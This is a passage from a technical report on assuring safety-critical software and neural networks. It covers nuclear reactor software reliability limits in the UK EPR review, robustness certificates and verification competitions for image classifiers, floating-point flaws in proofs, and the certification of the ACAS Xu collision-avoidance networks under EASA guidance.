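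Long service does not remove the difficulty, because it may cover only a tiny fraction of a system's possible inputs. Littlewood and colleagues imagine a system that reads 50 sensors, each on a 100-point scale. It has 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and trying them all at one per second would take around 10⁹² years.

### The UK EPR

The limit had a much more visible effect on the UK EPR, a reactor that the French companies EDF and AREVA submitted for review before any was built in Britain. Its main protection system ran on a computer platform called Teleperm XS, and other systems that would act if it failed ran on a second platform, SPPA-T2000 from Siemens. The companies claimed failure probabilities of 10⁻⁵ for the shared processing parts of Teleperm XS and 10⁻⁴ for SPPA-T2000.

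ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) describes the reliability claims for the two platforms as "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". One claimed reliability was ten times better than the normal limit, and the other was at the limit. The same company had originally developed both platforms, which made it harder to believe that they would fail independently. Less important systems could also send signals to more important ones, so a fault might spread to them.

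The companies could not simply claim lower reliability, because their own study found that more credible values would probably bring the plant's estimated risk close to or beyond the regulator's basic safety levels. *Step 3 Probabilistic Safety Analysis of the EDF and AREVA UK EPR*, from the Health and Safety Executive, then the parent body of the nuclear inspectorate, describes similar trials. Some runs with less reliable or less independent computers missed numerical targets, although the worst result came from a run with very conservative assumptions.

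After the regulator raised a formal issue in April 2009, EDF and AREVA agreed to lower both claims and add a third system that used no computers.

| System | Original claim | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| SPPA-T2000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Non-computerised safety system | not in the design | 10⁻³ |
| All of them failing together, if independent | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

The last row, found by multiplication, is the same before and after. So the companies weakened their claim for the software by a factor of 1,000, and the new hardware had to supply that factor. Nobody lowered the most important claim, which was about the protection of the plant as a whole.

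Testers can check the revised claims. For the main protection system, the companies planned 50,000 tests, including 46,500 statistical tests on one of its four divisions, just over the number needed for 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence. SPPA-T2000 was harder to examine, partly because it contained a lot of low-level code with documentation in German. The companies offered a manual review of its key software and 500 tests based on statistical principles. A claim of 10⁻² at 99% confidence needs 459 tests without a failure, so 500 could be enough for that claim but would have been far too few for the original 10⁻⁴.

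But no test can confirm 10⁻⁹, so the case for the whole plant now relies heavily on the systems being independent. The companies found that the two computer platforms shared some hardware and software components, and proposed replacing or avoiding them. They also agreed that the protection system would send data to less important systems but receive none from them, apart from exceptions they would have to justify. In 2013 ONR accepted that the companies could claim a combined reliability for the three systems, subject to more work as the designs were completed. At that stage the reliability data for the non-computerised system came from existing modules that its makers still had to develop further.

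### Process evidence and product evidence

Operators use a two-part procedure to justify software. The first part, "production excellence", means following recognised standards, managing quality and testing every function. It closely resembles the aviation approach and has the same weakness as evidence. Littlewood points out that even extensive data on a development process would show only how reliable its products are on average, and a new product might be worse than average.

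In the second part, independent confidence-building, people independent of the supplier examine the finished software, preferably with different methods from the supplier's. For the most important systems, ONR expects rigorous analysis of the source code. It also expects someone to translate the machine code back into a form they can compare with the specification, in case errors were introduced along the way. If the independent team finds many faults, the operator must correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks.

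This is considerably stronger than a record of the developers' effort, but much of it can't produce a failure probability. Only statistical testing does that directly, and ONR treats it as support, to be used where appropriate, for a case that should rest mainly on engineering analysis. For example, ONR suggests that an operator might justify a claim of 10⁻² by rigorously applying all the techniques in one grade of a standard and a selection from the next grade up. That number would come from a list of techniques, not from measuring the software. An operator who claims 10⁻⁴ after running 46,000 representative tests without a failure has much better grounds for the number than one who has only completed the rest of the procedure.

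### Does a fixed limit hold software back?

A fixed limit may discourage suppliers from improving their software. A supplier whose program had a true failure probability of 10⁻⁶ could claim no more for it than a competitor whose program was at 10⁻⁴, so it would have less reason to pay for the improvement. Designers might also add hardware that a plant with such reliable software did not need.

ONR says that future advances in software engineering could justify a lower figure, and that inspectors would assess the case. In practice this leaves little room for change, because a lower figure would require so much testing. Inspectors were already treating 10⁻⁴ as the normal limit when they reviewed the UK EPR, and it remained in the 2023 guide.

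I think the limit is still worth having despite its drawbacks, because it applies to what people can show before a plant operates, and the software can be more reliable than claimed.

### The 2026 revision

ONR is now rewriting the principles that this guide falls under. A draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) replaces the old principle on computer-based systems with a short one on "programmable safety systems". The new principle keeps both a good production approach and independent assessment as parts of the procedure. It also allows an operator that cannot demonstrate the reliability of one system to use diverse systems to reduce the target for each, which is essentially what happened with the UK EPR.

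The numerical limit is in the guide, and neither the old principle nor the new one contains it. More significantly, the new principle does not mention statistical testing, which the old one "highly recommended". This may just be a result of shortening the text. ONR (2026) explains in its consultation document that it wanted to cut the word count and separate the main expectations from detailed guidance. It planned to publish the final principles by the end of 2026, and the guide is due for review in December. If the revised guide also drops the recommendation, operators will have less reason to do statistical testing, which provides the only direct measurement of the reliability figure they claim.

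## Proofs that small input changes do not fool a neural network

No matter how many demands testers simulate for a reactor, they sample only some of its possible inputs. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Researchers have built tools that produce such proofs for neural networks, which are programs that get their behaviour from training on data instead of from written rules. Most of this work concerns classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into classes.

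People who rely on a classifier need it to be right on the inputs it will be given. Nobody can prove this for photographs, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "contains a stop sign." Researchers can, however, define a small change to an image, and they have known for over a decade that changes too slight for a person to notice can alter a network's answer. They therefore try to prove that the answer stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given one. A proof of this for one input is called a robustness certificate.

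### What a certificate covers

An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255 (here called grey levels). Researchers mostly use two measures of the distance between images. If *d* is the list of changes, then

- the ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change, max |*dᵢ*|
- the ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(*d₁*² + *d₂*² + …).

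An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value in the image change by up to eight grey levels. An ℓ2 limit restricts the Euclidean length of the whole change, which an attacker can concentrate in a few values or spread over many.

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Suppose it picks class *c* for the input *x₀*. It is robust at *x₀* within distance ε if, for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x₀*‖ ≤ ε and every other class *j*,

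score of *c* at *x* − score of *j* at *x* > 0.

The definition of robustness does not refer to an image's true class, so a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that small changes will not alter the label. These proofs cover only small changes to the test images, and a new photograph will almost certainly differ from every test image by more than that.

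### Interval bounds on a small network

The simplest way to get a certificate is to push ranges of values through the network. Take a network with two inputs, centred on *x₁* = 0.5 and *x₂* = 0.2, and let each change by up to 0.1. It has two hidden units that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

*h₁* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*)
*h₂* = ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂* − 0.6)
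margin = *h₁* − *h₂* + 0.05

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| *x₁* | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| *x₂* | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| *h₁* | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| *x₁* + *x₂* − 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| *h₂* | 0 | 0.3 |
| margin | −0.15 | 0.55 |

The proof fails because the lower bound on the margin, −0.15, is negative. But the network is robust here, because the true minimum is +0.05. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest *h₁*, which requires *x₁* = 0.4, with the highest *h₂*, which requires *x₁* = 0.6, and no input can have both values of *x₁*.

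Better verifiers track how the quantities depend on each other. One common method encloses each ReLU between straight lines. In this example, it raises the lower bound to exactly 0, which does not rule out a tie between the two classes.

An exact verifier splits the problem into two cases. If *x₁* + *x₂* is at most 0.6, then *h₂* is zero and the margin is *x₁* − *x₂* + 0.05, which is at least 0.15. Otherwise, *x₁* cancels out and the margin is 0.65 − 2*x₂*, which is at least 0.05. The margin is positive in both cases, so the proof succeeds.

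Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 50 could give about 10¹⁵. Practical tools use bounds that are quick to compute wherever they can and split into cases only where those bounds fail, which is called branch and bound. The worst case is still very slow, and a tool that runs out of time has neither proved that small changes don't fool the network nor found one that does.

A researcher with a weak verifier can also prove a weaker claim. If each input may change by only 0.05, the interval method alone proves a margin of at least 0.05. This certificate covers a smaller region, but the network and its dangers are unchanged.

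### Networks trained to be easy to prove

Developers can also change the network to make it easier to verify. During training, they compute a crude bound on the worst margin near each example and adjust the network to improve it, so that bounds that take little compute are more often enough for a proof later. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), gives results for image classifiers trained this way, with a verification limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

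| Images | Largest change per value | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 consists of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. Networks trained without regard to proof classify well over 90% of them correctly, while the network certified at 8/255 gets 57% of unaltered pictures right. For most uses, the proof is not worth that loss of accuracy.

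The first two rows also show how the tool can affect the choice of network. The standard network has higher certified accuracy than the wide one. But if every unfinished proof had succeeded, the wide network would have reached 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. A developer who chooses by certified accuracy may therefore reject the more robust network because its robustness is harder to prove.

### Limiting the network's sensitivity

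Another approach bounds how fast the margin can change as the input moves. If the margin changes by at most *L* (a Lipschitz constant) per unit of ℓ2 distance, then an input with margin *m* keeps its class within a distance of *m*/*L*. In the small network, each layer stretches distances by at most √2, so *L* is at most 2. The margin at the centre is 0.25, which certifies a distance of 0.125. This distance is exact, since raising *x₂* from 0.2 to 0.325 brings the margin to zero.

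In large networks, multiplying the layers' limits usually gives a bound too loose to be useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building each layer so that it cannot stretch distances. Its largest network has 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while earlier networks of this type mostly had 32 million or fewer. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the largest network reaches 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 36/255. A version trained for a distance of 1 gets 41.0% and 22.4%.

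The certified region has not grown in the same way. A 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 values, and a distance of 36/255 is enough to change 1,296 of them (fewer than 1%) by one grey level each.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works at almost any size. Instead of classifying an image once, the system adds random noise to many copies, classifies each and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability *p*A of more than one half, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

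*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p*A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and *R* is 1.16. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, this is 0.76 of a grey level per value. Concentrated on one spot, it is not even enough to turn a single pixel from black to white, which takes a distance of √3, or 1.73.

The certificate applies to the noisy voting system, so a developer who deploys the original network without the noise has no guarantee. It is also probabilistic, because the system estimates *p*A from samples, using the same calculation as for a run of tests with no failures. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that *p*A is at least 0.99931, which gives a radius of 1.60 at σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies agreed, the radius would rise only to 1.91.

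Smoothing still gives some of the best results at larger distances. The strongest versions have tended to use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classification, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). The method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) takes about a tenth of the time but still trails the diffusion-based versions on ImageNet. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a distance of 1.5. Hu and colleagues get 22.4% at the smaller distance of 1, but their guarantee is not probabilistic.

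### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which verifiers try to prove or refute thousands of properties within a time limit. The main track had 24 sets of problems in July 2026. It had 16 in the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182, so a high score is evidence of a powerful verifier but not of safe networks. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 with no answers marked incorrect. Its makers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it over two months.

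| Problem set | Parameters | Problems | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Network size is a poor guide to how hard a problem is to verify. VGGNet16 is a large network, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformers use the same design as modern language models, but the proposers cut them down to two or three layers so that verifiers might be able to solve the problems.

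The transformer problems also expose a weakness in the scoring. A tool called ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. Ladner and colleagues penalise a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The proposers had already removed most images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that this set may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT may have found a better method, but the score does not show whether its proofs are correct. The organisers want tools to eventually output proofs that others can check.

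A few problem sets are meant to reflect more realistic input changes. One covers small movements of a robot's camera, and the best tools settled 99 of its 100 problems. But the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

Another set of properties concerns chatbots, including whether a system recognises that a user is asking if it is human. A language model turns each sentence and its paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space. The verifier then has to prove that a small network gives the right answer throughout a box around those points. The two best tools proved 418 of these 1,080 properties and refuted the other 662. The proofs do not cover the language model, and paraphrases that were not used to draw the box may fall outside it. Some points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a refutation does not necessarily show that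 the network gets a real sentence wrong.

### Do attackers keep their changes small?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most papers on defending against small changes study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They ask what an attacker wants, what the attacker knows and which inputs the attacker can supply. An attacker might have to

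- make a change that nobody could detect beside the original
- preserve the content of a particular image or video
- supply something that merely looks unsuspicious
- include some required content, such as working malware
- meet no constraint at all.

Small-distance certificates address only the first of these, and the realistic examples that Gilmer and colleagues give mostly fall under the others. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers will tolerate cropping, a thick border or a film of a television screen, all of which are huge changes by either distance measure. Someone trying to fool a face-recognition system can wear a mask, and a guard would have no original image to compare it with.

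The usual reply is that robustness to small changes is a necessary first step. An attacker who can do anything can also make tiny changes, so a network that fails on them cannot be secure against that attacker. Small changes are also the ones researchers can define exactly, and the methods may later extend to more complex ones.

The logic is sound, but it shows only that small-distance robustness is necessary, and working on a necessary condition can be a poor use of effort if an easier attack remains open. Another drawback is that the CIFAR-10 network certified at 8/255 made far more mistakes on unaltered images, which a deployed system would certainly receive. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are reasons other than security to study small changes, but they object to papers that claim a security benefit without describing a plausible attacker.

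By this report's definitions, researchers disclose the drift in their formulas but often don't mention it when explaining why the work matters. Hu and colleagues, for example, introduce their work with driverless cars, medical images and malware, then certify distances that have no stated connection to failures in any of these areas.

### Proofs that fail on real computers

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers round after nearly every operation, so the deployed network is a slightly different function. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so a sum can depend on the order in which the computer adds its terms. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find false proofs from two verifiers.

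Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the difference between a network's theoretical output and its output on a real computer can be as large as an attacker likes. They built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or order of the computer's arithmetic, and every verifier they tested missed some of it. More careful arithmetic in the verifier does not solve the problem, because the verifier still bounds the theoretical function rather than the one the computer runs. The researchers expect that a practical solution will need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network.

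Ordinary networks appear to be much less exposed. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a certifier whose own code had been formally verified. The certifier issued false certificates, but for naturally trained 32-bit networks Murray found them only at distances of about two millionths or less. A search at the usual distances found none. When Murray altered the weights of a network that reads handwritten digits, its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates became false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

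Murray then built a certifier that accounts for rounding. The share of digit images that were both certified and correctly classified fell only from 95.4% to 95.2%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, but measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment raised it to 27.5%. The lower figures are a better basis for a decision, though they still depend on standard arithmetic and do not cover every type of specialised hardware.

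Other researchers verify the network as software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 problems. ESBMC, one of the better tools, answered 162 correctly and none incorrectly in its basic setup, but reached no verdict on the other 750. *TorchLean* (2026) instead provides machine-checked proofs that individual interval operations remain valid under 32-bit rounding.

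The competition has also had to deal with rounding. Its earlier rules allowed counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could score for proving a property and another for refuting it. In 2026 the organisers required the input to obey the limits exactly. They still tolerate a small discrepancy in the output, but a counterexample with such a discrepancy no longer counts against another tool's proof.

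### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove the needed claim itself. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

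This is far more ambitious than a robustness certificate. For a delivery robot, the claim might be that it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of injuring anyone during a day's work. Proving that would be much more useful than knowing that the robot's camera tolerates a change of one grey level.

The main objection is that the gap moves into the world model and the specification. A proof about the robot is only as reliable as its description of how children run, how wet floors behave and what counts as an injury. Software can meet its requirements and still crash an aircraft, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Rounding errors are a milder version of the same problem. They led to false certificates because the proofs relied on an inaccurate model of a computer, which is far easier to describe than a street. For a claim such as "this model will not help cause a mass-casualty attack",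 the world model would have to cover biology and the people who might misuse it.

Supporters can answer that a written world model at least lets other people find its mistakes. Its designers can make it deliberately pessimistic, and the system can watch for events that the model ruled out and fall back on something simpler. These are advantages over a test score with no stated assumptions. But somebody still has to show that the world model leaves out nothing that matters, including rare events. That evidence has to come from observation, which has the same limits that kept aircraft engineers from measuring a failure rate of one in a billion.

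## Certifying neural networks for aircraft

The movements of two aircraft are much easier to describe mathematically than those of traffic on a busy street. ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft, is therefore a good test of how close a proof can get to the needed claim that the two aircraft do not collide.

Engineers first built ACAS Xu as a lookup table, calculating the best advice in advance for a huge number of situations so that the drone's computer would only have to look it up. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for the computers that regulators approve for aircraft, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. The networks need less than 3 megabytes, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that they did as well as the table in simulation.

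Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system recommends the option with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn by 3 degrees. The system switches between the 45 networks according to its previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine options).

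### The ten properties

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a verifier of that name and tried to prove ten properties of these networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units, so splitting every unit into two cases could produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Reluplex instead searches for an input that violates the property while temporarily letting some units have impossible values. It repairs those units one at a time and splits a unit into cases only if the repairs keep failing.

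| | Property in words | Networks proved | Refuted | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is never the best option | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead and moving away, but slower than the drone: "clear of conflict" is never the best option | 42 | 0 | 0 |
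| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | Intruder near after "weak right": strong left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, for a different network: clear of conflict | 1 | 0 | 0 |

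The formal definitions are much narrower than these descriptions. Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying almost straight at the drone. The drone's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second, during which a strong turn moves the drone sideways by at most about 22 feet. Passing within 500 feet at the same height counts as a near mid-air collision, so if the aircraft are already at the same height, they will have one whatever the network advises. Property 4 is more useful, since the drone is overtaking the intruder and has a few seconds to turn.

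Property 6 covers just one of the 45 networks, and only intruders whose heading falls in a band 0.3 degrees wide. Yet in their introduction, Katz and colleagues say they proved, for example, that the system will always advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away. Their results for property 2 don't fit this claim. In 35 networks, Reluplex found a distant, slow intruder for which "clear of conflict" had the worst score of all. Katz and colleagues say this turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. That may be right, but it means somebody revised the requirement after seeing the result.

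Property 7 was the only property that covered a network's whole range of distances, directions and speeds, and the only one for which Reluplex reached no answer at all. Verifiers have since improved, and the winner of the 2026 competition solved all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu problems. But each problem still concerns only one network's output at one moment.

The properties have this form because Reluplex accepts only linear limits on a network's inputs and outputs. Katz and colleagues also tried to compare two copies of a network, but could do so only for small networks. A collision can take more than two minutes to develop, with new advice every second. Encoding 159 seconds of flight in the same way would take 159 copies of the network, with 47,700 ReLU units in total, plus equations for how the aircraft turn.

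Katz and colleagues mention the gap in a sentence suggesting future work to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions. Later papers were less careful. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes the results as "safety properties" of a collision-avoidance controller, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still cites them as a sign that the technique could verify real-world networks.

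### Following the aircraft until they meet

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the needed claim itself. They analysed the whole loop, in which a network gives advice, the drone turns, and a second later a network receives the new positions. They generously assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeys instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

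They also rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of inputs to check. Then they worked backwards from the collisions.

1. List every way the aircraft could be within 500 feet of each other at the same height, in about 1.27 million groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier positions, and keep the ones where the advice would lead to the collision.
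4. Repeat until no positions are left, which proves the group safe, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. That is beyond the system's range, so a collision can develop from an ordinary start.

The search usually found collisions in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other.

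Some of these cases are forgivable. In one, a slow drone starts turning as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but cannot get out of the way in time. A longer range might fix that. In another, the intruder approaches from behind and the drone is already moving clear of its path, but the system turns the drone back into that path. In a third, the advice flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured direction to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees.

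Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which the system was safe. They proved it safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, faster than airliners normally cruise, but only for the version with rounded inputs. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found another collision with the original networks.

Networks that satisfy most of the ten properties can still steer a drone into another aircraft. The proofs were correct, but the properties did not guarantee collision avoidance. Bak and Tran did not analyse the original table in the same way, so the fault may lie in the advice the networks learned to imitate as well as in the compression.

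Bak and Tran accept that no collision-avoidance system could prevent every collision if a faster intruder manoeuvred against it. The designers of the system they studied had judged it by whether it reduced collisions overall in 1.5 million simulated encounters based on real flight patterns. That is a reasonable measure of benefit to air traffic as a whole, but a system can do well on it and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

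Random simulation is also poor at finding these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters under their own assumptions. Batches in which the aircraft stayed at the same height throughout contained about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. The fastest drone to collide in those different-height batches was flying at 343 feet per second, far slower than in the case at 964.

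Other closed-loop proofs cover a narrower range of conditions. An earlier study proved safety for a simpler system related to ACAS Xu, with the two aircraft's speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, and the proof took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of ACAS Xu safe at the same speeds in about a minute. Up to 2022, other teams had verified the original networks in closed loop only for specific encounters with a small range of starting positions.

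Bak and Tran suggest that rounding could help with certification, since a drone that rounded its inputs in flight would behave like a large lookup table. This would change the system to make it easier to verify, as developers do when they train image classifiers for easy verification, but Bak and Tran expect only a small loss of performance. Engineers might also avoid the neural network altogether. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the ACAS-Xu lookup tables as compact diagrams of yes-or-no decisions instead.

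### What learning assurance asks for

Certifiers cannot simply apply DO-178C to a trained network, because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line from requirements. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise doesn't help either. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

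The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance", which requires developers to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The trained model must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with new inputs and tolerate small disturbances. Developers need training data that are complete, correctly labelled and representative of real use, separate data for testing, and bounds on how much worse the model might do on new data.

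All of this evidence applies only within a declared operating domain. For a camera that looks for other aircraft, the domain might specify daylight, certain weather and a range of altitudes. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes inputs that match the domain as an essential prerequisite for any guarantee about unseen data, so the aircraft also needs a way to detect inputs from outside it. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), defining the domain remains a key challenge, and EASA has set objectives without regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them.

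CoDANN II was the second of two studies by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. The first study used a system that guides landings by camera, and the second used one that spots other aircraft. The studies produced a development process and an analysis of when a guarantee about average performance would hold in flight. For example, engineers must check that the guarantee still holds when the network is moved from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware. Neither study was an approval, and the second includes a disclaimer that readers should not base expectations about future certification on it.

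A study with Collins Aerospace, a US avionics company, relied more on formal proofs. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that the team used formal methods, supported by statistics, to check whether a network was stable and robust and behaved as intended. The network estimated how much longer mechanical bearings would last, to help maintenance crews on the ground. EASA concluded that the tools needed further development before they could handle larger networks. The results were meant to inform MLEAP, a research project EASA launched in 2022 that used ACAS Xu as one of its three test cases.

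Collins also had a commercial interest in the outcome. According to slides by Collins Aerospace (2023), the project's goals included proposing formal methods as a way to comply with EASA's objectives and "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area". Suppliers benefit when a regulator accepts the evidence their own tools produce, though this doesn't make the methods any worse.

### How loose a generalisation bound can be

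A generalisation bound limits how far a model's true error rate can exceed the rate on the data used to train it. Suppose first that someone fixes a network before seeing *n* random examples. The chance that its error rate on those examples understates its true rate by more than *g* is at most e^(−2*ng*²). Training selects the network after seeing the examples, so the bound has to hold for all *N* networks that training could have selected. If the total chance of being wrong may be at most δ, then

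*g* = √((ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

A network with *W* parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2³²ᵂ different forms, so ln *N* is about 22.2 × *W*. With δ = 0.01, the formula gives these results.

| Evidence | Possible extra error with 1 million examples | Examples needed to get within 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, one ACAS Xu network (13,305 parameters) | 38 percentage points | 1.5 billion |
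| Training data, network with 10 million parameters | 1,053 percentage points | 1.1 trillion |
| Separate test data, network of any size | 0.15 percentage points | 23,000 |

An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound for the larger network is uninformative. Tighter bounds exist, but a separate test set works far better here because its bound has to hold for only one network. However, the guarantee no longer holds if developers repeatedly use the same test set to choose between models.

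Using separate test data again means counting tests without failures. If a network makes no mistakes on a million independent images, we can be 99% confident that it gets fewer than about 4.6 in a million wrong. At that rate, a camera system that processes 10 images a second could still make a mistake about every six hours. Software that tracks objects across images can compensate for isolated mistakes, but a network that gets one image wrong is likely to get the next one wrong too, because the two are almost identical.

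Both kinds of bound also concern average error on inputs like those in the data. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that developers typically combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis "to show the model will not fail under new inputs". A bound on average error cannot show this, because a network with a tiny average error, such as one for ACAS Xu, might still fail every time in one rare type of encounter.

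### What the rules allow in late 2026

EASA is still preparing its rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal gives technical guidance in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and that EASA opened it to public comment for three months. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) listed only the first proposal when it described its work to a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026.

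EASA's guidance has moved ahead of its rules. In June 2026, EASA released a draft that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where the human user may not be present during the operation (EASA, 2026). The draft covers such systems, but that doesn't mean they can get approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying it will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain nothing at assurance levels A or B, which are for software whose failure would be most serious.

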